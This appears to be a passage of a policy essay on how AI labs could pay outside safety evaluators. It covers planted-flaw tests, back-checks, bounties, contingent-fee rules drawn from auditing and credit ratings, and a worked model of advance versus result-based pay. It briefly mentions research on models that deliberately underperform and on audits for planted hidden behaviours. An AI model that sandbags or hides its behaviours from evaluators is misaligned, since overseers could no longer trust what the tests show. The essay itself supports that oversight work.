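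Payment by results can also reward guessing. AuditBench gave the agent ten guesses per run and counted the run as successful if any was right. This seems fine for comparing tools, since the agent did not know the list of behaviours, but the list is public. Someone who named ten of the 14 at random, without looking at the model, would be right 71% of the time, which beats the best tool. With one guess, they would be right 7% of the time. A payer would need new, secret flaws and a strict limit on answers. It should also include some models with no planted flaw, so that it doesn't pay an evaluator for always reporting one.

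The flawed and clean models must also look alike in every other way. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), an AI system audited medical prediction models, some with a planted flaw, only by sending them inputs. The researchers added the flaw as an extra layer in the tool that answered the queries, so they removed anything from the tool's error messages that could reveal that layer. Before the test, they also checked all 32 models to make sure that each flawed one answered every call in the same form as its clean twin. An evaluator with full access to a large language model would have many more places to look for signs of tampering.

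A single flaw is also weak evidence on which to base a large payment. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had one team of investigators examine ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and concluded that the results could not be used to estimate a detection rate. The team couldn't simply repeat the exercise, because it would no longer be blind.

Paying on several planted flaws separates better evaluators from worse ones more clearly than paying on one, provided the flaws are different enough that finding one doesn't guarantee finding the rest. Suppose one evaluator finds 80% of planted flaws and another finds 60%, a more realistic gap than 80% against 20%. With one flaw, the better evaluator's expected payment is only a third higher. If evaluators are instead paid for finding at least eight of ten flaws, the better one gets paid 68% of the time and the other 17%, which restores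 the four-to-one ratio. However, the better evaluator then goes unpaid about a third of the time despite doing all the work.

Eight is the right threshold here because exactly eight successes are 2.5 times as likely from the better evaluator, whereas seven are slightly more likely from the worse one. This comparison is called the likelihood ratio. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) proves a more general result for a client who buys answers from an AI provider and can't see whether it is using a good model or a cheap one. If the client may stop at any time, the contract with the smallest maximum payment follows a running likelihood-ratio test, and that payment grows as good and bad work become harder to tell apart. The client in that paper knows the provider's abilities but not its effort, but the paper's warnings about simpler contracts apply here too.

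Paying for each success can reward careless work if the client stops after the first one. Suppose a careful week of searching costs the evaluator $100,000 and finds the flaw 80% of the time, while a careless week costs $15,000 and finds it 20% of the time. If the evaluator can keep trying until it succeeds, the careful approach costs $125,000 on average and the careless one $75,000, for the same single payment. If the client instead pays only for an unbroken run of successes, it can leave after the first failure without paying anything, and a provider that expects this has no reason to do good work. Velasevic and colleagues design payments that preserve the incentive for good work whenever the client stops. A lab using planted flaws can more simply set the number of flaws and the time limit before the work starts.

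### Agreement with a second evaluator

Testing an evaluator with planted flaws only shows how it does on those flaws. The payer can also back-check randomly chosen parts of its real work, as the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat did.

Paying evaluators a bonus for agreeing with a back-checker gives them little reason to work carefully, because serious flaws are rare. Suppose 5% of models have one, a careful evaluator finds it 80% of the time, and nobody raises false alarms. An evaluator who does no work and declares every model clean will agree with a careful back-checker 96% of the time. A careful evaluator will agree 98.4% of the time. They disagree only when one finds a flaw the other misses. If careful work costs $100,000 more than no work, the bonus must exceed $4 million for careful work to pay off. If the back-checker also declares every model clean without doing any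 work, an evaluator who does the same will always agree.

Planting flaws in half the models raises the careful evaluator's advantage from 2.4 to 24 percentage points and reduces the required bonus to about $417,000. If no flaws are planted, the back-check should cover something that varies more than a verdict of clean or flawed, such as whether the evaluator read the transcripts it claims to have read.

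A back-checker can also repeat the first evaluator's mistake. A second evaluator that repeated METR's tests of GPT-5.4 but skipped the review of the successes would have confirmed METR's first, inflated estimate. So the back-checker should use different methods where it can, and the payer should not reward it for agreeing.

### Incidents after release

Real-world harm is the result everyone ultimately cares about, and evaluators can't change it by writing a more impressive report, but it is usually too rare to base their pay on.

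*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) models a company that can save money by skipping a safety measure. Skipping it causes harm with probability α, and if harm occurs, the company receives nothing. The company therefore weighs what it saves, κ, against α times its payment. The payer will pay at most R, the most the work is expected to be worth, so if κ is greater than αR, no payment proportional to results can make the company behave safely.

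The same arithmetic applies to an evaluator. Say a thorough search costs $50,000 more than a superficial one, and skipping it raises the chance of a visible incident by two percentage points. With a $1 million fee at stake, skipping the search costs the evaluator only $20,000 in expected pay. The fee would have to reach $2.5 million for the expected loss to match the $50,000 saved. Fallah and Jordan add random inspections that reveal whether the company took the safety measure, which work much better. In the example, suppose there is a 4% chance that the lab will inspect the evaluator's records and withhold the $1 million if it skipped the thorough search. This raises the expected loss to about $59,000, more than the evaluator would save, and the lab doesn't have to wait for an accident to find out.

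Incidents also depend on much that the evaluator doesn't control. The lab may ignore a warning, or its monitoring may catch the problem before anyone is hurt. If the contract penalises the evaluator only for incidents it didn't warn about, the evaluator's safest course is to warn about everything, and the lab would have to sort through the warnings as curl's maintainers did with bug reports.

### Paying everyone and taking it back from those who miss

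*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways for a government to pay private regulators of AI companies. The first is a bounty for every unsafe company that a regulator catches. Under the second, which they call a vigilant incentive, the government pays every regulator and takes the money back from any that fails to catch an unsafe company. They favour the second, for a reason that Shi's figures on deterrence also illustrate.

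In their model, each regulator chooses whether to invest in good staff and tools. A high-quality regulator spends 1 on this and, in their main example, has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A low-quality regulator spends nothing and catches nobody. A flat payment to all regulators would not affect this choice, just as a pure advance doesn't screen in Sun's model. The companies see the regulator's choice before they decide how safe to be. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are safe only when they face a high-quality regulator. With a bounty or vigilant payment of 1.2, the regulators' payoffs are as follows.

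| How companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row is decisive because a high-quality regulator there frightens companies into behaving safely, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. Under the vigilant scheme it keeps the payment, while a low-quality regulator loses it because the companies it watches are unsafe. Bova and colleagues simulate 50 regulators and 50 companies that copy whichever of their peers are doing best. Regulators learn not to invest under bounties, but many do invest under vigilant incentives. Some of them drift back after companies have become safe out of habit, since a regulator that does nothing earns the most in the first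 row.

Bova and colleagues also worry that bounties tempt regulators to fake or exaggerate findings, and that they set regulators against safety advocates inside AI companies. They point out that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if evaluators win future work mainly by catching people out.

The case against bounties depends on companies adjusting to the regulator. The middle row of the table shows companies that are unsafe whatever happens. There, investing pays under a bounty of more than 1.67, but the vigilant scheme requires a payment of more than 2.78. Many flaws in AI models are of this kind, because the lab doesn't know about them and so can't remove them before a good evaluator arrives. Planted flaws are an even clearer case, since whoever plants them can keep doing so however good the evaluator gets. The objection to bounties is therefore strongest for deliberate corner-cutting,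 such as skipping a safety test, and weak for a search for planted flaws.

The vigilant scheme also depends on someone discovering what the regulator missed, which the government always does in the model. If the government discovers a miss only with probability m, a low-quality regulator in the last row keeps its payment the rest of the time, so the payment has to exceed 1/m to make investing worthwhile. When the government discovers one miss in ten, it has to pay every regulator more than 10 for work that costs 1. Bova and colleagues accept that governments would need to monitor AI companies closely themselves.

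Limited liability is the remaining obstacle, because a payment can be taken back only if the evaluator still has the money. This is less of a problem in the model, where the low-quality regulator, which should lose the payment, has spent nothing on the work and ought to have all the money left. But its owners may have taken the money out by the time anyone finds the missed flaw. A careful evaluator that was merely unlucky has spent the money on salaries and could go bankrupt unless it has reserves like METR's. Bova and colleagues admit that few firms would want a business that one missed flaw could end, and they leave the problem of getting regulators to take part out of the model.

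The payer can avoid having to reclaim anything by holding back part of the fee until the check is complete. Suppose it promises g in total and advances an amount a of this that it can't recover. When companies respond to quality, a high-quality regulator ends up with g − 1 and a low-quality one keeps a. Investing in quality pays only if g − a is more than 1, so a vigilant incentive is possible under limited liability if the payer holds back more than the full cost of the careful work. If g is 1.2, the advance must be less than 0.2, and the regulator has to find more than 0.8 elsewhere to cover its costs. If the payer wants to advance the full cost of 1, it has to promise more than 2 in total.

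## Keeping the fee from bending the verdict

An accounting firm that accepted any of these result-based payments from a company it audits would no longer count as independent under American rules. In most of the United States, lawyers may not pay an expert witness a fee that depends on who wins the case. Professional standards forbid appraisers to tie their fee to the value they put on a house. In each of these jobs, a client pays an expert for an opinion that other people will rely on. If the fee depends on the opinion, those people can't tell whether the expert believes it.

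A percentage fee is easier to defend for Medicare's recovery contractors than for AI safety evaluators, because a hospital can appeal a finding it disagrees with. Someone who reads an unjustified clean report on an AI model doesn't know there is anything to appeal.

### How a bonus shifts a borderline verdict

An evaluator is rarely certain whether something it has seen is a serious flaw, so it has to decide how much suspicion justifies a warning. The fee can change that decision even if nobody lies.

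In an invented example, clearing a flawed model costs the evaluator $1 million in lost reputation, and a false alarm costs it $250,000. If p is the chance that the model is flawed, clearing it costs the evaluator p × $1 million on average, and giving a warning costs (1 − p) × $250,000. The two are equal when p is 20%, so an evaluator on a flat fee gives a warning whenever it thinks the chance is above 20%. How far a $125,000 bonus moves this threshold depends on what the bonus is paid for.

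| What earns the $125,000 bonus | The evaluator gives a warning above |
|---|---|
| Nothing (flat fee) | 20% |
| A clean verdict | 30% |
| Any reported flaw | 10% |
| A reported flaw that proves to be real | 18% |
| A correct verdict of either kind | 25% |

Even the bonus for a correct verdict makes the evaluator more lenient. The evaluator's own costs make a missed flaw four times as bad as a false alarm, but the bonus punishes both mistakes equally and so pulls the threshold towards 50%. The lab can prevent this by paying four times as much for a correct warning as for a correct clearance. If it pays c for a correct clearance and f for a correct warning, the threshold is

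(250,000 + c) / (1,250,000 + c + f),

which stays at 20% if f = 4c, for example with $25,000 and $100,000.

A lab can pay an evaluator for accuracy without biasing the verdict, but only if it knows roughly how much the evaluator loses from each mistake and eventually learns whether the model was flawed. It can count on learning this only when the flaws were planted.

### What company auditors may not accept

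The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates companies that sell shares to the public, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees their auditors. Under SEC Rule 2-01 and PCAOB Rule 3521, a firm that takes a contingent fee from an audit client is not independent of that client. PCAOB's *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards* defines a contingent fee as one the client owes only if the work produces a specified finding or result, or one whose amount is "otherwise dependent upon the finding or result".

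The ban covers every product or service the firm sells to the client, not only the audit. The Federal Register's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Ethics and Independence Rules* (2006) explains that the PCAOB was responding to concerns about the tax services accounting firms sold to audit clients, often for contingent fees.

In a letter to the accountants' professional body, the SEC's *Office of the Chief Accountant* (2004) repeated an example that shows why such side work matters. An auditor looks for more client spending that qualifies for tax credits and takes a percentage of the credits. The auditor earns more if the credits are larger, but must also judge whether the client's tax accounts are accurate. The professional body thought such fees were acceptable if the accountant could reasonably expect a government agency to examine the client's case. The SEC's staff disagreed, arguing that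 a firm due to receive 30% of a client's tax savings has even more of a common interest with the client when the government may challenge those savings.

If a lab planted a flaw in a model and paid an evaluator a bonus for finding it, the bonus would also end the evaluator's independence under the auditors' rule, even if the lab paid a flat fee for the public verdict on the same model.

Both rules exempt fees fixed by a court or other public authority. The SEC reasons that the two parties are less likely to share a financial interest when someone else sets the amount in the public interest. But the PCAOB exempts such a fee only if the fee does not depend on a finding or result. A bonus set by a government body for finding planted flaws would apparently be acceptable under the SEC's wording but not under the PCAOB's.

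Clients sometimes also pay their accountants extra, which the profession calls a "value added" fee. The SEC does not treat this as a contingent fee if the client decides on it entirely at its own discretion, after the work is over and without prior agreement. Any agreement tied to results breaks the rule, even "a wink and a nod". So does waiting to see how successful the advice was before deciding on the payment. The SEC warned that even a voluntary payment could damage independence, because the firm would hope for a large one and a dissatisfied client could withhold it.

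In 2002, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and its investment-banking affiliate agreed to pay $5 million to settle SEC charges over auditor independence. The SEC found that between 1996 and 2001 they had arranged contingent fees with 14 audit clients, for financial advice rather than for audits. The $5 million also settled charges over the firm's part in two other clients' improper accounting for its fees.

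### Rules written for inspectors and AI evaluators

European rules for certifiers and inspectors focus on how these organisations pay their staff. The EU's general template for product laws, adopted in 2008, forbids certifiers to tie the pay of managers and assessors to the results of assessments or the number carried out. ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, forbids paying inspectors in a way that influences the results. This is a narrower ban, because some pay can depend on a result without influencing it. Neither clause directly covers the fee that the organisation itself receives, though inspection bodies must also keep financial pressure from compromising their impartiality.

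The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies, which certify some high-risk AI systems, to be independent of the companies they assess and those companies' competitors. Notified bodies don't test general-purpose models such as GPT-5, but the EU has a voluntary code of practice for these models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must normally bring in independent, adequately qualified outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, unless, for example, they can't find any. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about what qualifications and independence these evaluators need. A fee for a clean verdict would be hard to reconcile with any meaning of "independent", but a bonus for accuracy might be acceptable.

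AI evaluators have also written rules for themselves. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that published a standard and checklist called AEF-1 in December 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes the standard's condition that the AI company must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. An evaluator could accept most bonuses and still meet that condition. A $30,000 bonus would hardly give a lab control of an evaluator that spends millions a year, though it might still influence a borderline verdict.

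The AI Evaluator Forum is more explicit about pay in its September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which cites AEF-1 as an example of the terms the Forum wants. The Forum asks embedded evaluators to refuse "any form of payment or other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings". "Other reward" is broad enough to include a promise of more work in return for a favourable report. The Forum also asks evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the lab. Apollo Research could fail this condition if OpenAI became a large customer for Apollo's monitoring tools while Apollo's team was working inside OpenAI.

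### Three fees under these rules

The table below compares a fee for a clean verdict, a fee for each flaw found, and a bonus for accuracy on a planted flaw or a back-check. The judgements about the standard for inspection bodies and the EU code are interpretations, since both were written for other arrangements.

| Rule | Clean verdict | Each flaw found | Accuracy | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
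| SEC and PCAOB rules | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Auditors of companies under SEC rules |
| EU template for product laws | Forbids for staff pay | Forbids for staff pay | Forbids for staff pay, except perhaps in a separate test | Certifiers under laws that include the clause |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Forbids for staff pay | Probably forbids for staff pay | Probably allows | Inspection bodies that adopt it or need accreditation |
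| EU code for general-purpose AI | Almost certainly forbids | Unclear | Unclear | AI companies that sign it |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids if read literally | Nobody, unless a contract or policy adopts it |

No rule in the table legally requires an organisation such as METR or Apollo to refuse a result-based fee from a lab. The restrictions come from their own policies and contracts, and from labs' commitments, such as OpenAI's promise never to make payment contingent on results. If a lab sold shares to the public, however, the SEC's rule would bar the firm auditing its accounts from also testing its models for a result-based fee.

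The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American proposals for outside assessment, including federal and state bills. If their drafters copied the auditors' definition, they would prohibit bonuses for finding planted flaws along with fees for clean reports. They could keep the bonuses legal by forbidding only payments that depend on whether the verdict favours the lab, but they would then need a separate rule for fees paid per flaw reported, which reward an evaluator for exaggerating.

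Even the strictest wording lets a lab pay for work it can check. The lab can pay more for a search with a larger token budget, or withhold money if the evaluator's records show that nobody read the transcripts. Neither depends on what the evaluator finds. Random inspections like those Fallah and Jordan propose would therefore be acceptable. They would discourage evaluators who plan to skip the work, but not diligent evaluators who aren't very good at it.

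The auditors' ban applies only during the period that the accounts describe and from when the firm signs the contract or starts the audit, whichever comes first, until the client relationship ends. A similar rule for AI would let a lab run a planted-flaw contest on an old model and pay the winner before hiring anyone to assess a new one.

### When banks paid for pleasing ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies, which rate how likely a debt is to be repaid, worked for something close to a fee for a clean verdict. Investment banks needed high ratings to sell securities made from bundles of home loans. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, found that agencies typically earned nothing for their first review of a bundle or for discussing with the bank how to structure it (Mondo Visione, *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements*, 2008). The bank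 paid only the agency it chose to give the final rating, so it could get free previews from several agencies and hire the one with the best rating.

In Sun's terms, the agencies received no advance and a large result-based payment if the bank liked the rating. A stricter agency was less likely to earn that payment, so the term bμ′ in the slope of the agency's payoff was negative. The payment therefore favoured lenient agencies, as a lab's fee for a clean report would. Paying the agencies in advance would at least have removed this bias.

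Rating shopping, or choosing among agencies' preview ratings, distorts ratings even if every agency is honest. If each of three agencies independently has a 20% chance of rating a bundle too high, a bank that asks all three has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one rating that is too high. Catering is worse, because the agency changes its own rating to win the business.

There is evidence of both. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008, and that their downgrades were more severe. A single rating is what one would expect if a bank had hidden less favourable ones. *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016) found that, below the top grade, mortgage securities with one rating also lost more than those with several. Investors seem to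 have suspected this, because the interest rates at which the single-rated securities first sold predicted their losses.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) studied collateralised debt obligations, which bundle together many debts, often including mortgage securities. Those with the top rating from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those with the top rating from only one. If the main problem had been issuers shopping for the most lenient agency, a second agency's agreement should have been reassuring. The paper also found that an agency tended to raise its rating above what its own model implied when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. So hiring two evaluators gives little protection if both want to please the lab.

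Moody's later agreed to pay nearly $864 million to settle with the Justice Department and several states over its ratings from this period. The company had acknowledged the conflict of interest in letting the seller of a security choose who rates it. The settlement covered several kinds of misleading statements about its ratings, so it doesn't show how much damage the fee alone did.

### What the 2008 agreement changed

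In June 2008, Moody's, S&P and Fitch agreed with Cuomo to charge banks for initial reviews whether or not the banks then chose them. They also agreed to disclose every bundle banks submitted for initial review, so that investors could see when a bank had consulted an agency and then not used its rating. The agencies would obtain the banks' own checks on loans before rating them.

The fee was meant to make agencies less likely to cater to banks, and the disclosure was meant to expose banks that shopped for ratings. An agency that has already been paid won't lose its fee by giving a bad rating, but the bank can still ignore that rating and publish a better one from another agency. A lab could do something similar by asking several evaluators for early impressions and commissioning a public report from the most favourable. Paying them all for the early work would not be enough to prevent this;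 the lab would also have to disclose whom it had asked.

The new fee's effect must have depended on how much of the total payment it covered. Suppose an agency spends $50,000 on an initial review and charges $500,000 for the whole job. Under the old terms, a rating that lost it the contract cost it $500,000 in fees. If the bank pays $50,000 for the review and $450,000 on selection, the agency no longer loses money on the review, but it still forgoes $450,000 if it displeases the bank. Only paying the whole $500,000 regardless of selection would remove the incentive to please the bank. CBS News' *N.Y. attorney general eyes credit ratings agencies* says the agreement required "partial upfront payments", which suggests that a good part of that incentive remained.

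Rhode's *An agency for change* reports that some market observers thought the reform did little about a more basic problem, that agencies can't provide reliable ratings as long as they are paid for them.

There was little chance to find out whether the agreement worked. According to Asset Securitization Report's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*, it covered only securities made from non-prime mortgages, which are riskier than ordinary ones. It ran for 42 months, and the agencies had six months to put it fully into effect. By then the market had collapsed, so researchers had hardly any new ratings of such securities to compare with the old ones. Cuomo's successor, Eric Schneiderman, later examined whether the agencies had complied, but compliance would not show that their ratings had become more accurate.

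Agencies kept catering to clients in at least one market the agreement did not cover. In 2015, S&P agreed to pay about $77 million to settle charges by the SEC and the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts over its ratings of securities backed by commercial mortgages. The SEC's head of enforcement said S&P had loosened its criteria to win business and then hidden the change from investors. Some of this happened in 2011, three years after the agreement.

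The case for paying in advance is still strong here, because the payer rewarded a pleasing verdict. It doesn't apply when the bonus is for finding a planted flaw, because replacing that bonus with an advance would remove useful screening without making anyone more honest.

### The hope of the next contract

A flat fee stops an evaluator from earning more on the current job by pleasing the lab, but pleasing the lab could still win the evaluator future work. That prospect works like a hidden contingent fee, equal to the expected profit from future work multiplied by how much a critical report reduces the chance of getting it.

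If an evaluator hopes for 20 more jobs from a lab and expects to make a $20,000 profit on each, the relationship is worth $400,000. If a critical report would cut its chance of keeping that relationship by 30 percentage points, a clean report is worth an extra $120,000. In the earlier example, this would raise the threshold for a warning from 20% to almost 30%, nearly as much as the explicit bonus for a clean verdict did, even though the contract follows every rule in the table.

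Auditors have long had the same problem. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned $52 million from it in 2000, about half of it for work other than the audit. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year. They kept Enron, which collapsed that December after admitting that its accounts had been wrong for years. The fees gave Andersen a reason to avoid a quarrel with Enron even without a contingent fee in the contract.

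Refusing the lab's money doesn't remove the problem either, because an unpaid evaluator still needs the lab to grant access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that the lab controls the terms whether it pays an evaluator or only invites one. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot deal with the pressure that comes from wanting future access.

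Individual researchers may have even more at stake than their organisation, because the lab could hire them. Bak-Coleman notes that one person who worked on METR's October assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. Under the AEF-1 checklist, evaluators report only whether their evaluation staff also work for the company or its direct competitors at the same time, so METR could truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. A similar rule for evaluators would cover recent jobs and consulting, but it would also need to include job offers. Since evaluators and labs hire from the same small group of people, excluding everyone with such ties might leave few experienced staff.

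*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators to reduce the risk that one becomes too close to a lab over repeated engagements. An evaluator that must leave after, say, two years can't win a third by writing a pleasing report. American audit rules require a company's lead audit partner to change every five years, but the firm can stay, so it still has future fees to protect. Rotating whole organisations would be difficult with only a handful of AI evaluators, and each new one would have to learn the lab's systems.

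Rotation would also remove the hope of another contract, which can encourage careful work when a lab wants its flaws found and will rehire evaluators who find them. That hope does harm mainly when the lab would rather not know about its flaws, which is also when it has the most reason to pick a lenient evaluator next.

The AI Evaluator Forum wants funding that gives evaluators confidence they will still have money after an unflattering report. A multi-year contract that the lab can't cancel would give them that confidence until renewal approached. Funding from another source would sustain it for longer, provided the lab had no say in that funding.

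*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) judges such support by whether the provider could withdraw it at its own discretion. The paper applies this test to twelve African evaluation projects and several international testing exercises. It treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but credits from a technology company as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that standard, METR controls its donations but not all of its computing, because some of it comes as free tokens from the labs it evaluates.

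## Setting the split between advance and result-based payment

A lab that pays evaluators for finding a planted flaw, and pays a separate flat fee for any public verdict, still has to decide how large the advance and the payment for success should be. Too large an advance attracts unreliable evaluators. If it is too small, reliable evaluators have to raise money at a high cost, which the lab ends up paying.

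### An invented example

The calculation needs six figures. These are all invented.

| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of a proper assessment | $1.0 million |
| Other work a reliable evaluator gives up | $0.2 million |
| Cost of a cheap version of the assessment | $0.3 million |
| Chance that a proper assessment finds the planted flaw | 80% |
| Chance that the cheap version finds it | 10% |
| Cost of outside money over the length of the job | 20% |

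The reliable evaluator does the proper assessment, while the unreliable one does a cheap version and gives up no other work. Each has to raise the money for any costs the advance doesn't cover and pay 20% on that money, whether or not it finds the flaw.

A flat fee of $1.2 million, paid in advance, just covers the reliable evaluator's costs and lost work. The unreliable evaluator also accepts this fee and makes a profit of $0.9 million.

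Now let the lab pay an advance a and a success payment s, both in millions of dollars. The reliable evaluator accepts if

a + 0.8s − 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.2(1.0 − a) ≥ 0, or 1.2a + 0.8s ≥ 1.4.

Each dollar of advance counts as $1.20 because it also saves 20 cents in finance costs. The unreliable evaluator refuses if

a + 0.1s − 0.3 − 0.2(0.3 − a) ≤ 0, or 1.2a + 0.1s ≤ 0.36.

Subtracting the second condition from the first gives 0.7s ≥ 1.04, so the success payment must be at least $1.486 million. At that minimum, the second condition becomes 1.2a ≤ 0.36 − 0.149, so the largest safe advance is $0.176 million.

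The lab then expects to pay 0.176 + 0.8 × 1.486 = $1.365 million, which is $0.165 million more than the flat fee. This difference is the cost of screening, and it equals 20% of the $0.824 million that the reliable evaluator has to raise elsewhere. The lab pays no information rent on top, because the reliable evaluator only breaks even.

At these exact amounts, both evaluators are indifferent between accepting and refusing, so the lab should leave a margin. With an advance of $0.17 million and a success payment of $1.5 million, the reliable evaluator expects to gain $4,000 and the unreliable one expects to lose $6,000. A much wider margin costs the lab little more. With no advance and a success payment of $1.75 million, the unreliable evaluator would expect to lose $0.185 million by accepting, while the price of screening rises only to $0.2 million. A lab that is unsure of its estimates should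 therefore prefer a smaller advance, as long as good evaluators can raise the money they need up front.

To use other figures, let C be the cost of the proper assessment, O the other work given up, c the cost of the cheap version, p and q the two chances of success, and r the cost of outside money. Then

- s = [(1 + r)(C − c) + O] / (p − q)
- a = c − qs / (1 + r)
- price of screening = r(C − a).

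If a comes out negative, no contract of this kind will keep the unreliable evaluator out and the reliable one in.

In the example, about 87% of the expected payment depends on the result. British departments have chosen very different splits for public services. The National Audit Office's *Outcome-based payment schemes* (2015) puts the result-based share at an expected 80% for the Work Programme, 10% of the contract's annual value at Doncaster prison, and 100% for a project to reduce reoffending among people leaving Peterborough prison. The report recommends starting from providers' costs and sources of working capital, as this calculation does.

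### Whether screening is worth its price

The lab should screen applicants if the share who are unreliable, multiplied by the loss from hiring one, is greater than the price of screening. If screening costs $165,000 and hiring an unreliable evaluator costs the lab $5 million, the break-even share is 0.165 / 5, or about 3.3%. If the loss is $1 million, the break-even share is 16.5%.

The loss is the hardest figure to estimate. Suppose 5% of models have a serious flaw and finding it early saves the lab $143 million. If the evaluators do as well on real flaws as on planted ones, the unreliable evaluator is 70 percentage points less likely to find such a flaw. Hiring it costs the lab an average of 0.05 × 0.7 × $143 million, or about $5 million.

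The share of unreliable evaluators should be measured among those who would apply for the flat fee, where it may be higher than in the field as a whole. Unreliable evaluators have much more reason to apply, because each makes $0.9 million on that fee while a reliable evaluator only breaks even.

### When a cheap search succeeds too often

The Work Programme shows what can happen when a figure like the cheap version's success rate is wrong. The department in charge expected 28% of participants to find work without help and 36% with the programme. According to the National Audit Office, the department's data were incomplete and it didn't test how a different economy would affect performance. The 28% estimate turned out to be too high, so the targets were too high as well, and by December 2012 every provider was on a performance improvement plan.

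In the example, screening stops working if the cheap version finds the flaw more than about 21% of the time. Even with no advance, the lab has to offer $1.75 million for success to attract the reliable evaluator. The cheap version costs $0.36 million including finance, so it becomes profitable when its chance of success exceeds 0.36 / 1.75, or 20.6%. This limit is hard to predict from the price, which is still only $0.198 million at a success rate of 20%. Just above 20.6%, no contract works at any price.

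Real success rates can easily be above this limit. In the AuditBench tests, the AI agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs through chat alone and in 58% with the best tool. If chat alone were the cheap method and the best tool the proper one, a test with a single flaw could not separate them. A test with ten flaws could, if success on each were independent of the others and the search for all ten fitted within the same budgets. The proper method would have a 58% chance of finding at least six flaws, and the cheap one a 10% chance. The lab could then advance $0.118 million and pay $2.16 million for six or more, at a price of $0.176 million.

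Choosing the right flaw can also help result-based payment distinguish evaluators with good tools from those without. In a study by Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent identified a model's trained scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs through chat alone, and in 15 of 16 when a helper model also wrote varied openings for the target's answers. But on the models that were hardest to audit, no tool raised the overall success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, so paying evaluators to find flaws that hard would not show which of them had good tools.

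A lab can measure the cheap version's success rate by running a cheap search itself before it offers the contract. Sixteen runs are too few, since one success in 16 is compatible with a true rate as high as 30%. Ten successes in 100 runs would put the upper limit at about 18%, just low enough for the example. The lab should repeat the test whenever better AI agents come out, because they may raise the success rate.

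The cheap version may also cost far less than $0.3 million. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that running nine models through nine tests of AI agents cost about $40,000. This suggests what an evaluator could produce with little effort, although the figure leaves out salaries and standard tests are not a search for a hidden flaw. At that cost, screening would work only if the cheap version succeeded less than 2.7% of the time. The lab could ensure this by planting two independent flaws and paying only if the evaluator finds both, which the cheap version would do 1% of the time and the proper one 64%. The price would be about $0.196 million, provided both searches fit within the budget.

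### In-kind support and the cost of money

Suppose the lab provides $0.7 million of support in kind, which is harder to divert than cash. The proper assessment then needs $0.3 million in cash and the cheap version needs $0.1 million. The conditions become 1.2a + 0.8s ≥ 0.56 and 1.2a + 0.1s ≤ 0.12, so the advance is $0.048 million and the success payment is $0.629 million. The lab expects to spend $1.25 million, including the support in kind, so the price of screening falls to about $0.05 million.

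The table shows this case and several others, with dollar amounts in millions. The break-even share assumes a loss of $5 million, and the last column gives the highest success rate the cheap version can have for any contract to work.

| Change to the example | Largest safe advance | Success payment | Price of screening | Break-even share | Limit for the cheap version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.176 | 1.486 | 0.165 | 3.3% | 20.6% |
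| Cheap version succeeds 20% of the time | 0.011 | 1.733 | 0.198 | 4.0% | 20.6% |
| $0.7 million supplied in kind | 0.048 | 0.629 | 0.050 | 1.0% | 17.1% |
| Outside money costs nothing | 0.171 | 1.286 | 0 | 0% | 20.0% |
| Outside money costs 7% | 0.173 | 1.356 | 0.058 | 1.2% | 20.2% |
| Outside money costs 12% | 0.174 | 1.406 | 0.099 | 2.0% | 20.4% |
| Outside money costs 44% | 0.180 | 1.726 | 0.361 | 7.2% | 21.1% |

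In-kind support makes screening cheaper but slightly less robust. It cuts the cost of the cheap version by two-thirds and the reliable evaluator's total cost by a smaller fraction, so an evaluator who does the cheap version can fail more often and still break even.

The 7% row is close to the cost of an ordinary one-year bank loan. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found median rates of 6.7–7.1% on new term loans to small businesses in the first quarter of 2026. It also found that banks were still tightening their standards, so a small evaluator may not get a loan at that rate, or at all. The 12% row roughly matches the cost of six months of venture capital at the 25% a year assumed earlier.

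The 44% row is an extreme case. Sun uses this annual rate for businesses that pay a bill after 30 days instead of taking a 2% discount for paying within 10. But Sun's formula gives 37%, and the rate reaches about 44% only with compounding.

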